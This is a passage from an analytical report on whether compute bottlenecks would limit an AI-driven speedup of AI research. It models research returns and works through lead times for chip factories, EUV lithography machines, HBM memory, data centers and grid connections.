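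Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may improve much further. These gains are harder to check, because testing a new architecture means training models with it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as faster inference, and less with new architectures. If so, abundant AI labor will go first to the work with the least room for improvement.

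### Taking chips from customers

A laboratory can raise its experiment compute immediately by serving fewer customers, but the gain is limited because the leading laboratories already use much of their compute for research. Downing reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If the rest went to research, moving all the chips that serve customers would raise research compute by at most half. By Epoch AI's estimates of the company's spending, the same move would have raised it by about two-thirds in 2025.

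Sholto Douglas's guess implies an output elasticity of 0.7, at which 50% more compute would make research about a third faster. If AI labor were so abundant that only experiments held research back, the same increase would make it 50% faster. Giving up final training runs would add even less compute, about 11% at OpenAI in 2024 by Denain and Wu's figures.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own clouds, and that the developers may have no power to reassign the chips used there. Developers may also already be using some of the chips that serve customers for training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules its training around the hours when customers are busiest.

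Companies differ in how much revenue they give up to keep computing capacity for their own research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that Google DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for the company's computing capacity, even though this can limit near-term cloud sales. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that Google's cloud business took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter. By contrast, Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies, while Elon Musk sidelines some of SpaceX's own AI projects.

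The SpaceX deals show that a laboratory can also take chips from other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that it and the four other best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half. One laboratory could therefore multiply its compute severalfold without new chip factories if it could pay enough, but all five together could only a little more than double theirs. Laboratories fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue, so one that expected an acceleration might be able to give up sales for a while if it first persuaded its investors.

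### Why a spurt can stall

Cunningham and colleagues show how a real acceleration can fade when AI improves only part of what a model needs. Suppose training a model takes two processes, and the compute costs of the two add up. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the total cost, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Let both start at 2. Each process then costs half a unit of compute, the total is one unit, and A is 1. Now suppose AI doubles A₂ every three months and nobody improves A₁.

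| Month | A₂ | Total cost | A | Rise in A over three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 6 | 8 | 0.63 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 9 | 16 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 12 | 32 | 0.53 | 1.88 | 6% |

Efficiency never doubles, because the process that AI can't improve still requires half a unit, though extrapolating from the first three months would predict that efficiency triples within the year. The work on A₂ goes as well in the last quarter as in the first, but by then A₂ requires so little that improving it further barely raises overall efficiency. This is the CES function with σ = 0.5 again, applied to two parts of an algorithm instead of labor and compute.

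The size of the spurt depends on the initial split of costs. If the process that AI improves accounts for 90% of the cost instead of half, efficiency rises 6.4-fold in the same year, and the limit is a 10-fold rise. In reality, people would also keep improving A₁. If they do so at the old pace, efficiency eventually grows at that pace too. In the example with equal costs, the spurt leaves efficiency up to twice as high as it would otherwise have been. A new spurt begins if AI learns to improve A₁ as well.

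The formula applies to processes that a model needs together, not to a choice between two complete training methods, because a laboratory can drop the worse method and the resources it requires. A forecaster who sees AI speed up one kind of improvement therefore has to check whether the other resources are still needed. For instance, faster kernels don't change the number of operations, but an architecture that needs fewer operations could make some of those kernels unnecessary.

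### Fast progress in some fields only

AI could also speed up its own development without improving much faster at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy but don't feed back into AI research. If algorithmic efficiency improves twice as fast but each gain adds half as much to broad capabilities, those capabilities improve no faster than before.

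This could happen because the ways around a shortage of human data work best on tasks with checkable answers. AI research, mathematics and programming have many of these. In AI research, for example, an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from such fields, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and nearly a thousand vulnerabilities found in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. By contrast, Chan and colleagues expect that advances in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

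METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast covers only well-specified tasks, where this kind of training works best. It is good evidence of faster progress in programming, but much weaker evidence of faster progress in work such as designing clinical trials.

Progress is uneven within AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in recent system cards, models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If research needs both skills, the acceleration could stall as it does in the table. Models' judgment is harder to check than their speed, but it has been improving. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64%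 of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

Narrow progress could still become broad. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while being used to improve benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would matter most in fields where data is expensive. Until someone finds one, a forecast of faster AI progress should state which tasks it covers.

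## How long chips, factories and power plants take to build

Compute is fixed only in the short run. A laboratory can't get a new chip factory this month, but it could get several within ten years. Whether a compute shortage can stop a software-driven acceleration therefore depends partly on lead times, the time between deciding to build physical capacity and being able to use it.

Software can improve much faster than that. As Chan and colleagues point out, a laboratory can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if AI did all the research, the returns to research stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimate, and no other bottleneck appeared. A chip factory ordered at the start of those 18 months would hardly have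 started production by the end.

Compute would still grow in the meantime as chips that companies ordered earlier arrived, but its growth would follow plans made before the acceleration began. Only the capacity that companies add in response to the acceleration takes the full lead time to arrive.

### Chip factories and the machines inside them

An AI chip contains logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. For chips sold in 2025, Epoch AI assumes that factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package them with the memory about 8 weeks before it ships. Making a chip therefore takes about four months once a factory has room for the order.

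TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the company's October results call. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year.

The company is now building much faster than that. In *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the same call, 张 (2026) counts nearly 25 projects under way. TSMC had just announced an additional factory in Tainan for the 3-nanometer process, which the next generation of AI chips will use. It plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months after the announcement. In Arizona, TSMC has finished the building for its second factory and is installing the equipment, but volume production won't start until the third quarter of 2027, even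 though TSMC has brought that date forward. Equipping a finished building therefore takes most of a year.

Tainan is probably close to the fastest case. TSMC already makes 3-nanometer chips there, so it has trained staff and a working factory to copy. It may also have begun preparing before the announcement.

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. TSMC plans $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026, while Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that chip factories cost so little compared with what people pay for AI hardware that Nvidia could subsidize whole new generations of them. But a factory takes years to earn back its cost, so its owner has to believe demand will last.

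The factories also need lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% to that capacity in 2027 and was looking into adding another 30% in 2028, which would let it make about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

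Three months later, ASML said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand. It is now looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). An order for 2030 would spend most of the four years in a queue, since a machine doesn't take that long to assemble.

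A buyer can sometimes shorten its own wait by paying more, but this makes someone else wait longer. The whole queue moves faster only if ASML makes more machines per year. According to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of the July results call, ASML's planned expansion doesn't need new clean rooms. This suggests that clean-room space limits production less than ASML's suppliers do. Suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers, would have to expand before ASML could increase production much further.

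### Packaging, then memory

Advanced packaging was the first part of the supply chain to limit AI chip production. From late 2024 to early 2025, four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, that capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. The shortage eased within about a year, so not every part of the supply chain takes as long to expand as chip factories do.

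Memory became the next bottleneck. Newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, while the older H200 has 141. Memory's share of the four designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Part of the additional memory came from supply that had been going to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls cut off these sales. The four American designers increased their orders during 2025 and were using nearly all of the world's HBM by the second half of the year.

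Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

Taking over other buyers' HBM could work only once, because by the end of 2025 those buyers had almost none left to give up.

Any further growth has to come from new production lines. Memory makers are adding capacity for both HBM and ordinary memory, according to Statementdog's summary of ASML's July call. The three companies that make HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix lines and the EUV machines inside them. Memory makers wait in the same queue as TSMC for ASML's EUV machines, and new generations of memory need more EUV steps than older ones,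 so a shortage of memory lengthens the wait for equipment to make logic dies.

### Data centers and electricity

Data centers go up faster than the rest of the supply chain would suggest. Among the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing the racks of chips and connecting the network typically takes 150 days after the roof is finished.

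Construction has also sped up. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which used satellite images to follow 138 American projects, finds that build times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground. This figure excludes the time developers spend before groundbreaking getting land, permits and a promise of electricity, as well as every project that never gets them.

The wait for electricity can be longer than the construction. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter by Ambition Capital, reports that developers could often get power within two to three years in 2024, but that by 2026 a grid connection took four to seven years in many of the main AI markets. It gives no method for the range, so the numbers are only a rough guide. It also reports that the developer QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months, so money can shorten at least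 some of the wait.

One way around the grid queue is to use existing power equipment at factory sites. For two decades, developers put data centers where closed factories had left unused power lines and equipment. Google's first data center was across from a former aluminum plant, according to Patel. Data centers now need more equipment than closed factories left behind, so Patel expects that equipment makers will have to expand. OpenAI's planned site in Lordstown, Ohio, will likely draw on a substation that already serves the Foxconn plant there, according to Epoch AI.

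A developer can also generate electricity on site, usually from gas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives this as one reason to build in Texas, which has abundant natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles. The developer then avoids the wait for a grid connection but still has to wait for generating equipment, and Ambition Capital says lead times for critical power equipment have also been growing.

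Local opposition can close off sites. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed another OpenAI site, in Michigan. A developer that loses a site has to start over elsewhere with land, permits and power, and has fewer towns to choose from.

In smaller countries, the total supply of electricity would be a limit. Epoch AI estimates that data centers using 30 gigawatts would need about 25% of all generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. The United States and China could supply 30 gigawatts more easily.

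Chips currently seem scarcer than electricity worldwide. TSMC sent its own teams to check power supplies and data center construction in the United States, and concluded that demand for chips would still exceed supply. It was speaking to worried investors, whom it had reason to reassure, but it would also lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that nobody could power.

China has plenty of electricity, but that can't make up for its shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI compute added since 2022 at about 10%, including chips it makes itself, and the American share at 72%. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Its best chips also need more electricity for the same work, but China has enough power to make up for that.

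### Why compute has grown so quickly anyway

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, despite these waits. That average includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If they keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate. This slowdown seems to have begun, since the stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured.

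Over two years, compute would grow 11-fold at the older rate and about 6-fold at the newer one.

Most of the physical links in the chain have grown more slowly than compute.

| What grows | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| TSMC's advanced packaging capacity | About 2.6-fold in 2024, 1.9-fold in 2025 |
| Worldwide HBM sales, in dollars | 1.9-fold in 2025 |
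| Standard EUV machines made | 1.3-fold, planned for 2027 |
| TSMC's total capacity | Less than 1.1-fold, historically |

Better chips explain much of the difference. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100, according to Epoch AI, a gain of about 1.8-fold a year over nine years. At this rate, the number of chips has to grow only 1.4-fold a year for their total computing power to grow 2.5-fold. The supply of components has to grow faster than the number of chips, though, because newer chips use more silicon and memory.

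Computing capacity can grow fast despite long lead times because companies order ahead. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI could not have added that much power in two years if every step, including applying for grid connections, had started from nothing in 2023. It used sites, power connections and factory capacity that other companies had begun to prepare earlier.

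Chips have also become more efficient. Since 2024, the record computing power of a single data center has doubled every seven months, while the record electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This implies that the largest sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year.

The four American designers took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. Phones, PCs and network equipment took most of the rest, so the designers could get several times as many dies by outbidding those buyers. But they can't use a die without packaging and memory, and they already took more than 90% of both. A given chip design combines the three components in nearly fixed proportions, so the elasticity of substitution between them is close to 0.

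Hardware also improves faster for some uses than for others. In the year that total compute grew 2.6-fold, Epoch AI's index of the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The index counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If experiments depend more on arithmetic than agents do, new hardware adds more to AI research labor than to experiment compute. A laboratory's experiment compute could then fall relative to its research labor even while its supply of chips grows quickly.

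### What AI could shorten

AI can speed up the mental work in a project. It could plan a site, draft permit applications, schedule contractors and find out why a cooling system has failed. The benefit depends on what share of the lead time these tasks take up.

Suppose a data center needs 6 months of planning and paperwork, 12 months of waiting for equipment and power, and 12 months of construction, one after the other. If AI cuts the planning by 90% and the construction by 20%, the project takes about 22 months instead of 30. Eliminating the remaining planning would save less than another month.

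If AI sped up all developers' paperwork, they would join the queue for equipment sooner, but manufacturers would still deliver the same number of machines each year, so the queue would get longer. Permitting has a similar limit, because an AI can write an application in minutes but can't remove a public hearing or overturn a town's ban.

Existing factories offer faster gains. A factory's yield is the share of its dies that work. If AI helped engineers find the causes of defects and raise the yield from 70% to 85%, the factory would produce 21% more good dies from the same machines. The extra chips could ship about four months later. ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. Strong demand for these upgrades pushed its service and upgrade revenue above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026. These gains are also limited, since yield can't exceed 100%.

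Better chip designs can get more computing out of the same factories. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, the number of Google's AI chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. AI could help design such chips sooner, but each new design would still take months to manufacture.

Much of the physical work is harder to speed up. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, and many of them take a set time in a furnace or a chemical bath. People have to assemble lithography machines, pour foundations and install cables. Capable robots might eventually do this work faster, but someone would have to build them first, in factories with their own lead times.

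### An acceleration that begins today

Suppose AI takes over most AI research in December 2026 and progress accelerates for two years. The table shows when new capacity could become available if companies decided to add it on the first day and the lead times above still held.

| Response | Earliest effect |
|---|---|
| Taking existing chips from other uses | Within weeks |
| Making AI chips instead of phone chips | April 2027, if memory and packaging are available |
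| Raising factory yields | About four months after engineers find each improvement |
| Building a one-gigawatt data center | December 2027 to mid-2030 |
| Making more EUV machines than ASML now plans | 2028, with the chips coming later |
| Building a chip factory as fast as TSMC's in Tainan | July to December 2028 |
| Getting a new grid connection in a crowded market | End of 2030 to end of 2033 |

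During the first year, almost all new chips would come from existing factories. A laboratory could buy more of them than it had planned, but most of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers. The memory shortage will probably last until the end of 2027, which would limit the gain from making AI chips instead of phone chips.

Two factories would add to the supply in the second year. The Arizona factory could ship its first chips around the end of 2027, and the new Tainan factory around the middle of 2028. TSMC planned both before the acceleration, so they help keep compute on its present path rather than raise it above that path. If TSMC approved another factory in response to the acceleration, it would deliver its first chips just as the two years ended.

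Compute therefore still grows during these two years, but its growth can hardly speed up. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 6 times as large by December 2028. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, unlimited research labor would then allow 12.5 times today's research effort, compared with 2 times today. But research effort would still rise about 6-fold if labor only grew in step with compute. Unlimited labor would therefore make research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, both at the start and at the end of the two years. If emergency measures raised compute 20% above its trend, the speedup would be 2.4-fold instead of twofold.

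Keeping compute on trend will also be expensive. Nvidia's chips became about 37 times as cost-effective between the P100 and the GB300, which is roughly 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, growing compute 2.5-fold a year requires spending to grow about 1.7-fold a year, from nearly $1 trillion now to almost $3 trillion in two years. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. If investors or voters refuse to support such an expansion, less compute would be available for an acceleration than the trend implies.

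If the acceleration lasted five years, decisions made at its start would matter much more. By the end, new chip factories would have been producing for about three years, ASML's suppliers would have had time to expand, and some of the grid connections developers requested on the first day would be ready.
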